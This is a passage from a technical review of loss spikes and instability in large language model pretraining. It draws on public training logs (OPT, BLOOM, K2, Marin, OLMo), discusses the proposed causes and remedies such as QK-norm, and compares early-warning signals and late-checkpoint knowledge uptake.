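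Liu and colleagues call spikes that do no lasting harm benign and destructive ones malignant. In their K2-65B run, malignant spikes could last more than 100 steps. The K2 team distinguishes narrow spikes from wide ones. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) makes the same distinction in its report on Ling, a 300B mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. Ling's developers found that a wide spike could lower benchmark scores almost to the level of random guessing.

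The K2 team's software therefore restarts a run only if the loss stays above a floor for a whole window of steps and also passes a higher peak somewhere in that window. For the 375B K2-Horizon, the window was 10 steps, the floor 0.97 and the peak 1.2. These thresholds suit a run whose loss sits around 0.9, and the team has to reset them when that level changes. After a restart, training resumes from the last checkpoint before the spike:

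t_rollback = ⌊t_spike / I⌋ · I

With a checkpoint every I = 250 steps, a spike at step 199,555 sends the run back to step 199,500.

### The early logbooks

Public logs of large training runs go back at least to 2021. *ML Engineering* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) lists the chronicles that the BigScience project kept that year while experimenting with models of roughly 100B parameters. It also lists 2022 logbooks for Meta's OPT-175B, BigScience's BLOOM and the Chinese model GLM-130B.

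Meta released the OPT-175B logbook together with its training code. *OPT* (2022) describes interruptions from both hardware failures and loss divergence. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts over two months, plus an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. When the loss diverged, the team usually recovered by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. Early in the run, they also lowered the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried replacing Adam with a simpler optimiser, but it didn't help. The number of restarts in a logbook is therefore a poor estimate of the number of loss spikes, because hardware failures may have caused most of the restarts.

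BigScience (2022) started training the 176B BLOOM model on 11 March 2022 and expected the run to take three to four months. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, a retrospective account from the engineering side, reports no stability issues during that run and partly credits small initial weights. The project had met numerical problems earlier, in its 104B experiments, when Corby Rosset proposed a more stable way to calculate attention in 16-bit arithmetic.

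### Two long spikes in K2-65B

K2-65B has the most useful record for researchers because its developers kept the broken models. Based on the published token counts and batch size, consecutively numbered checkpoints from the main training phase are a little under 4 billion tokens, or roughly 900 steps, apart.

According to LLM360 (2024), the first major spike began after checkpoint 160 (about 0.6T tokens) and lasted about 34 checkpoints. The team restarted training from checkpoint 160, and the loss stayed normal until a second spike at checkpoint 186 (about 0.7T tokens), which lasted about eight checkpoints. Together the two spikes cover around 160 billion tokens, more than half of a Pythia run.

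The sources disagree on how long the team let the spikes run. Liu and colleagues write that training proceeded for "a few steps" after each spike, but 34 checkpoints would be about 30,000 steps. The longer figure is more plausible, because the released checkpoints from the first spike go up to at least number 178, some 16,000 steps after the restart point. An early version of the notes put the second spike at checkpoint 160 as well, but the Hugging Face user yukiontheiceberg later corrected it to 186.

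Both sets of spike checkpoints are public, each in its own repository. For the first spike, LLM360 lists every second checkpoint from 160 to 178, ten in all. The team also uploaded the normal checkpoint for each spike checkpoint. Researchers can therefore compare the damaged and healthy versions of checkpoint 170, which share the same weights up to checkpoint 160. Ordinary checkpoint suites don't allow this comparison because the developers keep only the branch that worked.

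The listed checkpoints are about 1,800 steps apart, but a loss spike can begin within a single step. These pairs are therefore better suited to studying how a long spike affects a model than how it starts.

### Marin 32B

The Marin project trained its 32B model in public in 2025, using a scaled-up version of a recipe that had worked at 8B. Trial runs at 22B and 70B had also been smooth, but the 32B model's loss spiked far more often than the 8B model's had. Outsiders who saw the loss curve disagreed, with opinions ranging from "doomed" to acceptable. The team continued because the loss recovered quickly after each spike.

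Marin's retrospective describes three attempts to calm the run between steps 56,400 and 80,000 (1.9T to 2.7T tokens):

- At about step 56,400, the team lowered the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2. Typical gradients were about 0.2, and much larger ones had often come just before a spike.
- At about step 72,200, they began to shrink any weight update that was more than two standard deviations larger than the recent average.
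- They also set the run to skip such updates altogether, a method taken from OLMo.

These measures at best made the spikes milder. The limit on updates was accidentally off for a few thousand steps between about steps 74,000 and 80,000, which may have contributed to the worse instability the team saw then.

The loss then spiked and didn't return to its old level. Marin's separate account of the repair describes the spike as tiny in absolute terms, so a rule based only on spike height could have missed it.

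The team went back to the weights from step 80,000 and tried several ways to continue. Skipping the problematic step didn't help. Rebuilding the optimiser's record of recent updates kept the run steady for a few thousand steps, but then the spikes came back. Switching from Adam to Muon, a newer optimiser, looked good at first, but the loss spiked a little later and eventually began to climb.

The team eliminated the spikes by adding QK-norm, which rescales the query and key vectors before attention compares them. They restarted from the step-80,000 weights with a 1,000-step warm-up. The loss rose at first because the attention heads had to adapt, but it recovered within 200 to 300 steps (about 10 billion tokens according to the retrospective, or 6.5 billion according to the earlier account). The model then trained for another 80,000 steps (2.7 trillion tokens) with QK-norm.

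This is a single run, so it can't show that QK-norm would have the same effect elsewhere. But the failed restarts serve as rough controls, because they began from the same checkpoint without QK-norm and the instability returned.

The same model later had a false alarm. Near step 190,000, in the final phase, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, but the loss on held-out text didn't move, which suggested that the data was the cause. The shuffling program had put similar documents close together, and the model had reached a stretch of different text. The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the phase with a better shuffle and a cleaner selection of mathematical text, and the shift didn't recur.

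### K2-V2 and K2-Horizon

For K2-V2, the K2 team reports that the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of the run (4.9T tokens) and that they were most frequent in the first 20%. In the same report's summary of lessons, the team instead gives the unstable period as the first 30%. One severe spike occurred at about step 464,000 (4.6T tokens), and the software restarted the run automatically. The team kept training through narrow spikes and went back to an earlier checkpoint only for wide ones, because it had seen that wide spikes sometimes hurt performance on later tasks.

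The K2-Horizon runs show that training can still become unstable after its early part. The team applied the same z-score rule to every pretraining run in the family and grouped the flagged steps into episodes. An episode starts when z passes 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps. The table separates episodes in each model's final history from those on erased branches, which are stretches of training that the team discarded when it resumed from an earlier checkpoint. A rollback here means going back by more than the 250 steps between checkpoints.

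| Model | Episodes in the final history | Episodes on erased branches | Share in the first 40% of the run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

The 32B model, the closest counterpart to K2-V2, had 52% of its spikes in the first 40% of the run, and the 7B model had 43%, compared with the 40% expected if spikes were spread evenly. The K2 team suspects the difference from K2-V2 comes from the learning rate, which stayed at its peak in all these runs except the 0.9B one.

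Model size doesn't predict instability either. The 7B and 32B models trained on identical batches, but the 7B model had almost five times as many unstable episodes. Its longest rollback was 22,124 steps, or about 440 billion tokens.

The largest model had the most difficult run for its length. Of its 40 rollbacks, 35 followed a spike. Most spikes were short, and half of the phase 1 episodes in its final history lasted four steps or fewer. Some places in the run were much harder to pass:

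1. Near step 199,555 (6.7T tokens), the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from step 199,500.
2. The spike came back. Over ten resumptions, six attempts reached step 199,538 and five of them spiked there or within the next few steps.
3. The team went back to step 196,000, and this time the model got past the spot.
4. New spikes appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, and moved on only after the team had gone back to step 200,000.

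The team deliberately set no limit on how often the monitoring software resumes from the same checkpoint, because engineers can see from repeated failures at one step that the checkpoint needs attention.

Mid-training, which used a lower learning rate for most of its length, was much more stable. Over the four mid-training stages, the 375B model had 12 spike episodes in its final history and three rollbacks of at most 1,249 steps each.

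### Developers who report no serious spikes

DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671B parameters, on 14.8T tokens without an irrecoverable loss spike or a rollback. In 2025, Moonshot reported no loss spikes at all over 15.5T tokens for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and credited MuonClip, its version of the Muon optimiser. The 375B K2-Horizon model needed 40 rollbacks over a similar 15.1T tokens, but the other two runs show that large models can be trained without spikes on that scale.

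A run reported to have no "irrecoverable" spikes may still have had any number of spikes that passed by themselves. Even a report of "no spikes" depends on the threshold. The K2 team's rule, for example, counts single-step jumps, which may not be visible in a printed loss curve.

A loss curve can also be smooth because the training system corrected for spikes. Ling's developers made their system skip any update that came with a spike and put that update's text back into later batches. If the spike persisted, the system lowered the learning rate. They consider spikes difficult to eliminate completely.

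### What the records leave out

Discarded branches are usually the largest omission from a final model's history. In phase 1 of the 375B K2-Horizon run, 69% of the 267 spike episodes happened on branches that the team later discarded, leaving 83 in that history. But the total of 267 overstates the number of separate problems, because it counts spikes again each time the run repeats the same steps. More than forty resumptions from step 200,500 can add many episodes from one bad stretch. For K2-V2, the team counted an abandoned branch only if its loss had clearly departed from normal before the branch ended.

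A failure can also occur without a loss spike. At one checkpoint during the mid-training of the 3.7B K2-Horizon, scores fell by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and about 15 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The training loss showed no spike. By the next evaluated checkpoint, both scores had risen above their earlier values.

Most runs that developers abandoned are missing from the public record. Marin documents its failed branches but leaves them out of its token totals, and few other developers document theirs at all. The detailed records come mainly from projects that decided in advance to work openly. They show what can go wrong and what has fixed it in particular cases, but we can't tell from them what fraction of large runs become unstable.

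The table sets the episodes side by side. Token counts are approximate, and a dash means that no figure or action is on record.

| Run | When | What happened | What the developers did | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2022) | – | Loss diverged | Tighter gradient limit, another optimiser, lower learning rate, restarts | Lower learning rate and earlier checkpoint allowed recovery | *OPT* |
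| BLOOM, 176B (2022) | – | No stability issues | Small initial weights | Run completed | *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* |
| K2-65B, first spike | Checkpoint 160 (0.6T tokens) | High loss for about 34 checkpoints | Restart at checkpoint 160 | Normal until checkpoint 186 | LLM360 |
| K2-65B, second spike | Checkpoint 186 (0.7T) | High loss for about 8 checkpoints | Restart from an earlier checkpoint | Run completed | LLM360 |
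| Marin 32B (2025) | Steps 70,000 to 80,000 (2.3T to 2.7T) | Frequent spikes, then one that didn't recover | Gradient and update limits, rebuilt optimiser state, Muon | Spikes ended after switch to QK-norm | Marin |
| Marin 32B, final phase | Near step 190,000 (6.4T) | Loss shifted, held-out loss unchanged | New shuffle and data mix, from step 160,000 | Shift didn't recur | Marin |
| Ling, 300B (2025) | – | Narrow and wide spikes | Skipped updates, reused the text later, lowered learning rate | Steady benchmark gains | *Every FLOP Counts* |
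| K2-V2, 70B (2025) | Mostly first 40% (up to 4.9T) | Narrow and wide spikes | Automatic rollback for wide spikes | Run completed | *K2-V2* |
| K2-Horizon 32B (2026) | 52% in first 40% (up to 8.8T) | 105 episodes | 13 rollbacks | Run completed | *K2-Horizon* |
| K2-Horizon 375B (2026) | Throughout 15.1T | 376 episodes, including replays | 40 rollbacks and many restarts | Run completed | *K2-Horizon* |
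| DeepSeek-V3, 671B (2024) | Over 14.8T | No irrecoverable spikes | No rollbacks | Run completed | DeepSeek |
| Kimi K2, about 1T (2025) | Over 15.5T | No spikes reported | MuonClip optimiser | Run completed | Moonshot |

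## What causes loss spikes, and is there any warning?

Nobody has established what causes loss spikes in large runs, and the review *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the question as open. Researchers have several partial explanations, most of them worked out on small models. These trace the spikes to the gradient, the optimiser, the attention layers or numerical rounding. More than one may be right, since a fault in any of these can spread to the others.

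### Gradients that multiply through the layers

In *Spike No More* (2023), Takase, Kiyono and colleagues noticed in early experiments that loss spikes tended to come with a sudden growth in the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient), so they asked what keeps that norm small.

Each transformer layer has two sub-layers, attention and a feed-forward network. Each sub-layer adds its output to its own input, and the part that passes through unchanged is the shortcut. In the usual layout the sub-layer first normalises its input, which means dividing it by its standard deviation:

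y = x + F(LN(x))

The argument then runs as follows:

1. To reach the first layer, the gradient travels backwards through every sub-layer, and each one multiplies it by a matrix.
2. The gradient norm at the first layer is therefore at most the norm at the last layer times the product of the sizes of all these matrices.
3. Thanks to the shortcut, each matrix is the identity plus a contribution from the sub-layer, so its size is at most 1 plus the size of that contribution.
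4. The contribution grows with the sub-layer's weights. It also grows as the shortcut shrinks, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies everything.

For the feed-forward network, this gives

size of the matrix ≤ 1 + C · σ₁σ₂ / σₓ

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two weight matrices, σₓ is that of the shortcut, and C depends only on the width of the layer. Attention has a bound of the same form. The product makes small differences matter. If the second term is 0.01 in each of 48 sub-layers, the gradient can grow at most 1.6-fold. If it is 0.1, the limit is 97-fold.

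It follows that the sub-layers should start with small weights and the shortcut should be large. Common practice meets only the first condition. Developers usually initialise the embeddings, which form the shortcut in the first layers, with a standard deviation of √(2/5d), or about 0.01 for a model of width d = 4,096. The original transformer multiplied its embeddings by √d, but recent implementations leave out this scaling.

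Takase and colleagues tested the conditions on models with 350M and 1.7B parameters. The loss of the standard 1.7B model spiked early and exploded at about step 13,000. Scaling up the embeddings, or normalising them as BLOOM's developers did, prevented the spikes and allowed a higher learning rate. Gradients still spiked with methods that did not meet the conditions, including some that other developers had recommended.

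The derivation simplifies by assuming normally distributed weights and activations, a single attention head and no non-linear activation function, although an appendix reaches the same conclusion for the common activation functions. A high upper bound also allows a spike but doesn't guarantee one. And since the calculation describes a model at the start of training, it can't by itself explain spikes that come trillions of tokens later, as they did in the K2-Horizon runs. Those later spikes would require something to get worse during training.

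### Shrinking averages and growing outliers

Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, measured weights and activations across the pretraining of OLMo 7B 0724, an Ai2 model whose training run had been unstable. The average size of the weights, excluding the embeddings, fell throughout. The activations, measured on 500 documents, also shrank in every layer except the last, and they were smallest in the early layers. Takase and colleagues argue that small activations in early layers magnify gradients.

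The decline contrasts with a 2021 finding by Merrill and colleagues that the weights of T5, an older Google model, kept growing even as the loss converged. Merrill suggests that the difference may come from weight decay (which shrinks every weight slightly at each step), the learning-rate schedule, the optimiser or model size. The feed-forward weights in Pythia follow a third pattern, growing first and then shrinking or levelling off, so there doesn't seem to be a general rule.

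A few weights and activations went the other way. One of Merrill's measures of outliers compares two ways of adding up n weights θ:

norm-sparsity = √n · ‖θ‖₂ / ‖θ‖₁

‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖θ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. The measure is 1 if all weights have the same size, and about 5 for 99 weights of size 1 and one of size 100. In OLMo, the measure fell at first and began to rise after 40,000 steps (about 170B tokens, if the batch was as large as OLMo 2 7B's). Activation outliers appeared early in training. At the embedding layer, ten activations ended up above the range they had at initialisation, while layers after the twelfth had at most one each.

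Outliers are a problem because developers train in low precision to save time and memory. The common format bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits. Around 100, it can represent only multiples of 0.5, so adding 0.2 to 100 gives 100.

This is a correlational study of one run. Merrill didn't change anything to see whether the spikes would stop, and claims only that these dynamics "may explain" the instability. Ai2 later tested one part of this explanation. OLMo's weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − 0.1η at every step, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, an embedding that received no gradient would lose 63% of its size in about 33,000 steps. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, a run that applied this decay to its embeddings had shrinking embeddings, a rising gradient norm and more spikes than a comparable run that didn't. Ai2 had also tried all of Takase and colleagues'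 remedies, but these affected the speed of convergence, so OLMo 2 instead exempts the embeddings from decay.

### Adam steps that are too large

Another explanation puts the fault in the optimiser. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the weight by

η · m / (√v + ε)

Dividing by √v makes the typical step about as large as the learning rate, however large the gradients are. But v adjusts slowly when the gradients change. The setting β₂ controls how slowly, and at the common value of 0.999, v averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps.

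Suppose a weight's gradient has been 0.01 for a long time, then jumps to 1 and stays there. With β₂ = 0.999 and the usual β₁ = 0.9 for m, the next three updates are 3.3, 4.3 and 5.0 times the learning rate, because v still reflects the old, small gradients. With β₂ = 0.95, they are about 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 times the learning rate.

Molybog and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, trained four models with 7B to 546B parameters and saw prominent loss spikes in the largest. They blame Adam because it was the only element common to all large training runs up to then, though they found that the data and architecture affect how severe the instability is. That inference is weak, and the logbooks give it little support. The OPT-175B team replaced Adam with a simpler optimiser, which didn't help, and Marin's switch to Muon only postponed the spikes.

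Small models give better evidence. On a bowl-shaped loss surface with curvature λ, gradient descent with learning rate η overshoots the bottom by more at each step once λ exceeds 2/η. Adam divides its updates by √v, where v is a running average of squared gradients. This changes the effective curvature, so a run can cross the limit when v becomes small even if the surface hasn't changed. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) tracked this in small networks. The loss spiked only when the effective curvature along the gradient stayed above the limit for a sustained period, and a predictor based on this matched every spike in the experiment.

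The same picture may explain why many spikes go away on their own. In a two-parameter model from *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The weights then land in a flatter region, where the curvature is 2.01, below the limit of 2.11, and training settles down. Whether spikes in large runs work this way is still an open question.

A lower β₂ has helped in practice. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that the loss of MIST, a family of chemistry models, sometimes jumped and never came back down. A low β₂, combined with moving the normalisation to the input of each sub-layer, prevented this. Stronger weight decay only delayed the jumps, and a much lower learning rate prevented them but led to a higher final loss.

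### Attention scores that grow without limit

The attention calculation doesn't limit how large the scores (the products of queries and keys, also called logits) can grow. Two keys with scores of 1.0 and 1.1 get attention weights of 0.475 and 0.525. If queries and keys all become ten times longer, the scores become 100 and 110, and nearly all the attention goes to the second key. A small change in the model's weights can then switch the head's attention from one token to another. In low precision, very large scores can also overflow.

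QK-norm guards against this by rescaling the vectors first. In *OLMoE* (2024), adding it prevented a large spike in the gradient norm and slightly improved the loss, though it slowed training by almost 10%.

OLMo 2 combines QK-norm with a second change. Instead of normalising the input of each sub-layer, it normalises the output:

y = x + RMSNorm(F(x))

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so with this layout no sub-layer can add an enormous vector to the shortcut, however large its weights are. But nothing now controls the size of the input to attention, which is probably why the change also needs QK-norm. Ai2 found that neither gave good results alone, but together they reduced both the spikes and the slow growth of the gradient norm.

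Ai2 measured the effect with a spike score, the percentage of steps on which a quantity is at least seven standard deviations from its average over the last 1,000 steps. A score of 0.40 means four such steps in every thousand.

| Change in OLMo 2 | Spike score before | Spike score after |
|---|---|---|
| All weights initialised with a standard deviation of 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Normalised sub-layer outputs and QK-norm | 0.108 | 0.069 |
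| No weight decay on embeddings | 0.16 | 0.092 |

The rows have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the changes. For the initialisation test, Ai2 deliberately caused spikes, mainly by shortening the learning-rate warm-up.

That first row also fits poorly with Takase and colleagues' advice to keep sub-layers small. The old OLMo initialisation gave later layers smaller output weights, with a standard deviation of about 0.002 in the 32nd layer of a 7B model. The new initialisation uses a standard deviation ten times larger in that layer and is far more stable. Takase and colleagues derived their condition for models that normalise sub-layer inputs, so it may not apply to OLMo 2's layout. Ai2 says the new initialisation is more stable because it keeps activations and gradients at a more even size from the first layer to the last.

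#### Why clipping wasn't enough

Marin's limits on gradients and updates had little effect on loss spikes, but QK-norm ended them. The 375B K2-Horizon run clipped its gradients on about 1.5% of steps in phase 1 and still had 267 spike episodes.

A likely reason is that clipping limits the size of a single step, while the instability builds up in the weights over many steps. If queries and keys have grown until attention is very sensitive to small changes, a smaller step leaves them large, and the next bad batch can still cause a spike. Adam also undoes part of the clipping. If clipping halves every gradient, m and √v both halve and the update stays almost the same, so a limit close to the typical gradient size, like Marin's, has less effect. QK-norm changes the function that the model computes, so long queries and keys no longer produce extreme attention scores. Kimi K2's spike-free run also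 supports this explanation, since its MuonClip optimiser limits the attention scores. The explanation is still an inference, and confirming it would require recording the attention scores of an unstable run and showing that they grew before the spikes.

There is little evidence that skipping steps helps. Marin's team took the method from OLMo 2, but *2 OLMo 2 Furious* doesn't list it among its stability changes. Ling's loss curve in *Every FLOP Counts* improved with skipping, but the developers tested it together with their other measures against spikes, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

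#### The batch as trigger

Ai2 found that many of the batches on which spikes occurred contained long repetitions of the same few tokens. Masking these passages in the loss removed many gradient spikes, but not the slow growth of the gradient norm. However, a passage that caused a spike in a large model might not cause one in a small model, or after the data was reshuffled. The text seems to cause a spike only when the model is already vulnerable. Ling's developers similarly attributed spikes to interactions between the data and the state of the optimiser.

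The OLMo 2 recipe as a whole seems stable, at least at small sizes. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) retrained the 1B model and saw no significant spikes in the loss or the gradient norm. Ai2's earlier experiments had found more frequent spikes in larger models, so the 1B run is only modest evidence that the recipe is stable at larger sizes.

### Do spikes announce themselves?

The reports seem to disagree about how much warning there is. Marin's team observed that the size of the weight updates always spiked before the loss did. *K2-Horizon* concludes that the gradient norm gives little warning. Huang, Wang and colleagues claim in the first version of *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability* (2026) that they can detect faults thousands of steps before the loss diverges.

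Marin's observation may be weak evidence that large updates give useful warning of loss spikes. A training program computes a batch's loss before it updates the weights, so if a bad update causes a spike, the loss can't show it until the next step. The update would come first even if the lead were a single step, and Marin's account doesn't include the lead time. A large update came before every spike, so the signal has perfect recall, but its precision is unknown because the account doesn't include the number of large updates that had no spike after them.

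The K2 team modelled the probability that a spike begins at a given step of the 375B run from the gradient norm over the preceding steps, controlling for how recently the run had spiked or restarted and how often it had spiked lately. Only the gradient norm in the last ten steps (0.34B tokens) was a clear predictor. Each standard deviation increase in its logarithm was associated with 1.9 times higher odds of a spike in phase 1 and 1.8 times higher odds in phase 2. The gradient norm 11 to 100 steps before had no measurable effect. The K2 team suspects that the rise in the last ten steps is already part of the spike.

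Even taken at face value, the signal is too weak to justify stopping a run. Phase 1 had 267 spike episodes in at least 210,000 steps, so the chance that one begins at any given step is at most 0.13%. A gradient norm two standard deviations above normal would raise this to about 0.46%.

Gradient bursts were often harmless in other runs too. In the OLMo generation before OLMo 2, large gradient spikes often came before loss spikes, but they were more frequent than loss spikes. *OmniOpt* (2026), a comparison of optimisers, found isolated single-step bursts in runs that converged normally. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025) describes the usual single-number signals, including gradient norms, attention scores and update sizes, as ambiguous early predictors.

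#### A slow fault with a longer warning

Huang and colleagues studied a different kind of failure. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 8B parameters, 1B active per token, and deliberately corrupted the arithmetic in the backward pass of its attention layers. In the harshest setting, they removed every explicit fraction digit from two of the quantities involved. Such rounding errors have the same bias at every step, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of samples n, while random errors largely cancel and their sum grows only in proportion to √n.

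The accumulated error should push the weights along a few directions. To detect this, Huang and colleagues computed the effective number of directions in the change in attention weights over 500 steps, using a formula like RankMe's, and compared the result with a healthy run.

At step 15,000 of the harshest run, this number was 87% of the healthy value. A cruder measure, which depends mainly on the single strongest direction, was at 51%. The same measures of the weights themselves were still at 97% and 96%, and the loss and gradient norm were still falling. The loss began to rise near step 19,000, about 4,000 steps later. With a milder fault, the signal was also visible before the loss began to rise at step 36,000.

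This is the longest advance warning reported here, but it depends on comparing the signal with that of a healthy run with the same settings, which a developer training one very large model doesn't have. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in the first version that their theory doesn't predict when the signal will appear, and they give no false-alarm rate. In the mildest setting, the signal had departed from the healthy run by 10% at step 35,000, yet they mark no upturn in the loss for that run. This could be a false alarm or a warning of a failure that hadn't happened yet. The current version, retitled *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, makes the more cautious claim that faults become visible before the usual training metrics get worse.

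#### Different signals, different failures

The table compares the signals. A dash means that there is no figure.

| Signal | Models | Lead time | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight update | Marin 32B | – | – | Marin |
| Gradient norm | OLMo, early 2024 version | Often before loss spikes | Gradient spikes outnumber loss spikes | *2 OLMo 2 Furious* |
| Gradient norm | K2-Horizon 375B | At most 10 steps | Very frequent at any useful threshold | *K2-Horizon* |
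| Effective curvature | Small networks | Must persist before a spike | None in the experiment | *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* |
| Directions of recent updates | 8B mixture-of-experts model with injected faults | About 4,000 steps | – | Huang and colleagues |

These signals measure different things. The gradient norm is the size of the gradient before Adam rescales it, and the update is the step that results. If v has become too small, an ordinary gradient can produce a huge update, so Marin's signal could fire when the K2 team's doesn't. Huang and colleagues' signal tracks the direction of hundreds of updates, regardless of their size. It targets a fault that builds up over thousands of steps, so it may miss sudden faults, and many of the 375B model's spikes lasted only a few steps.

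So the three findings can all be true. The effective-curvature signal comes closest to predicting loss spikes, but Huang and colleagues think such measurements take too much compute for routine use in the largest runs. The PolyPythias training maps are also limited as a warning, since they were mainly useful for identifying broken runs after the fact.

For now, developers mostly detect spikes rather than predict them. Every half hour, K2-Horizon's monitor checks the last 35 minutes of training loss. It has one threshold for restarts and a lower one that only alerts the engineers. A ten-step warning would be of little use to this monitor, but it might help a system that decides at every step whether to apply an update. Marin's signal is the natural candidate for that. A proper test would repeat the K2 team's analysis with update sizes in place of gradient norms, and count the large updates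 that weren't followed by a spike.

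## What happens when training continues far past Pythia's token budget?

Much of the evidence so far comes from models that stopped at 300 billion tokens. OLMo 1B trained on ten times as much text as any Pythia, and Olmo 3 32B on about 18 times as much. The amount of text per parameter gives a different order, using nominal sizes:

Pythia-1.4B: 300 billion ÷ 1.4 billion ≈ 214 tokens per parameter

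OLMo 1B: 3 trillion ÷ 1 billion = 3,000 tokens per parameter

Olmo 3 32B: 5.5 trillion ÷ 32 billion ≈ 172 tokens per parameter

By this measure, Olmo 3 32B is slightly less overtrained than Pythia-1.4B, even though it trained on much more text. The table lists both with models from the other suites.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Token count ÷ Chinchilla-optimal budget |
|---|---|---|---|
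| K2-65B | 1.4T | 22 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.3T | 25 | 1.25 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1T | 40 | 2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5T | 172 | 9 |
| K2-V2 70B | 12.25T | 175 | 9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.3T | 214 | 11 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4T | 571 | 29 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.9T | 843 | 42 |
| OLMo 1B | 3T | 3,000 | 150 |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 5.0T | 5,600 | 280 |

The smallest Pythias have even higher ratios of training text to parameters and lose some accuracy late in training, but they may be too small to be a good guide to larger models. An effect that appears only in the newer suites could depend on the total amount of text, the amount per parameter, or something else in the training recipe.

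### Learning new facts

Developers often continue training a finished model on new material, such as medical papers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, tested whether late checkpoints learn from such material as well as early ones do. They trained each OLMo checkpoint they tested on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, mixed with 130 encyclopedia-style paragraphs about invented people and things. The training data included 70 of these paragraphs ten times, worded differently each time, and the other 60 once.

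Uptake is the percentage improvement in the log probability the model gives to the correct endings of 1,950 test sentences about the invented facts. Forgetting is the percentage drop in average accuracy on six standard benchmarks. The table gives both for OLMo 1B at two learning rates. Token counts here and below come from spreading 3 trillion tokens evenly over the run's 738,000 steps.

| Checkpoint | Uptake, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Forgetting, 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Uptake, 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Forgetting, 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
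|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 118,000 (0.5T tokens) | 25.2% | 10.5% | 21.6% | 2.4% |
| Step 369,000 (1.5T) | 24.8% | 12.9% | 23.0% | 3.2% |
| Step 554,000 (2.3T) | 21.4% | 17.0% | 23.7% | 4.6% |
| Step 738,000 (3T) | 18.8% | 19.5% | 22.6% | 7.3% |

At the higher learning rate, uptake fell after step 118,000 and forgetting nearly doubled by the end of the run. The final checkpoint gave the invented facts in paragraphs it saw only once a lower probability after the extra training than before. At the lower learning rate, uptake hardly changed with the age of the checkpoint, although forgetting still increased. The older model's disadvantage therefore depends a good deal on how far the new training moves its weights.

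Kim and colleagues trace the decline to the feed-forward layers, which they treat as a memory:

FFN(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each row of the matrix V is a memory vector. The first part of the formula, f(x · Kᵀ), gives every memory vector a coefficient, and the layer outputs the sum of the vectors weighted by these coefficients. Let c̄ᵢ be the average size of vector i's coefficient over a set of texts. Knowledge entropy is then

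H = −Σ_layers Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, with pᵢ = c̄ᵢ / Σₖ c̄ₖ

This is the entropy from the RankMe formula, applied to memory vectors. It is high if the model uses all its vectors about equally and low if it relies on a few. The proposed mechanism is that each memory vector's gradient during training is proportional to its coefficient, so a model that relies on a few vectors keeps overwriting them with new facts.

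Knowledge entropy fell throughout the OLMo 1B and 7B runs, and its correlation with uptake was 0.94. That correlation is weak evidence, because any two quantities that drift steadily over the same run will correlate strongly. The fall is also small. For OLMo 1B, the values range from about 143.3 to 143.9, a difference of less than half a percent. However, the last layer changed most, and a small change in a logarithm can hide a larger one in a single layer.

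Kim and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the final OLMo 1B checkpoint. They scaled up the input weights of the half of its memory vectors with the lowest coefficients. The altered model learned more new facts and forgot less, while scaling those weights down made both worse. But the altered model still did worse than earlier checkpoints with similar knowledge entropy, and scaling up the weights harmed the overall results of checkpoints from the first half of the run. Knowledge entropy may be part of the cause, but something else also changes during training.

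Pythia-1.4B's knowledge entropy also falls, yet its uptake of new knowledge improves, as OLMo 1B's does early in its run. Kim and colleagues think this is because Pythia's training stops too soon. They say OLMo 1B becomes stable at around step 118,000, or about 15% of its data. Pythia-1.4B's training ends before this point, at 300 billion tokens, and they think its random initial weights still have a large influence at that stage.

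This holds only if training length is measured in tokens. Pythia-1.4B received 143,000 weight updates, which is more than 118,000, and the timing of induction heads suggests that the number of updates also matters. Whichever measure is right, a study of Pythia alone would have concluded that later checkpoints learn new facts better.

### Harder to fine-tune

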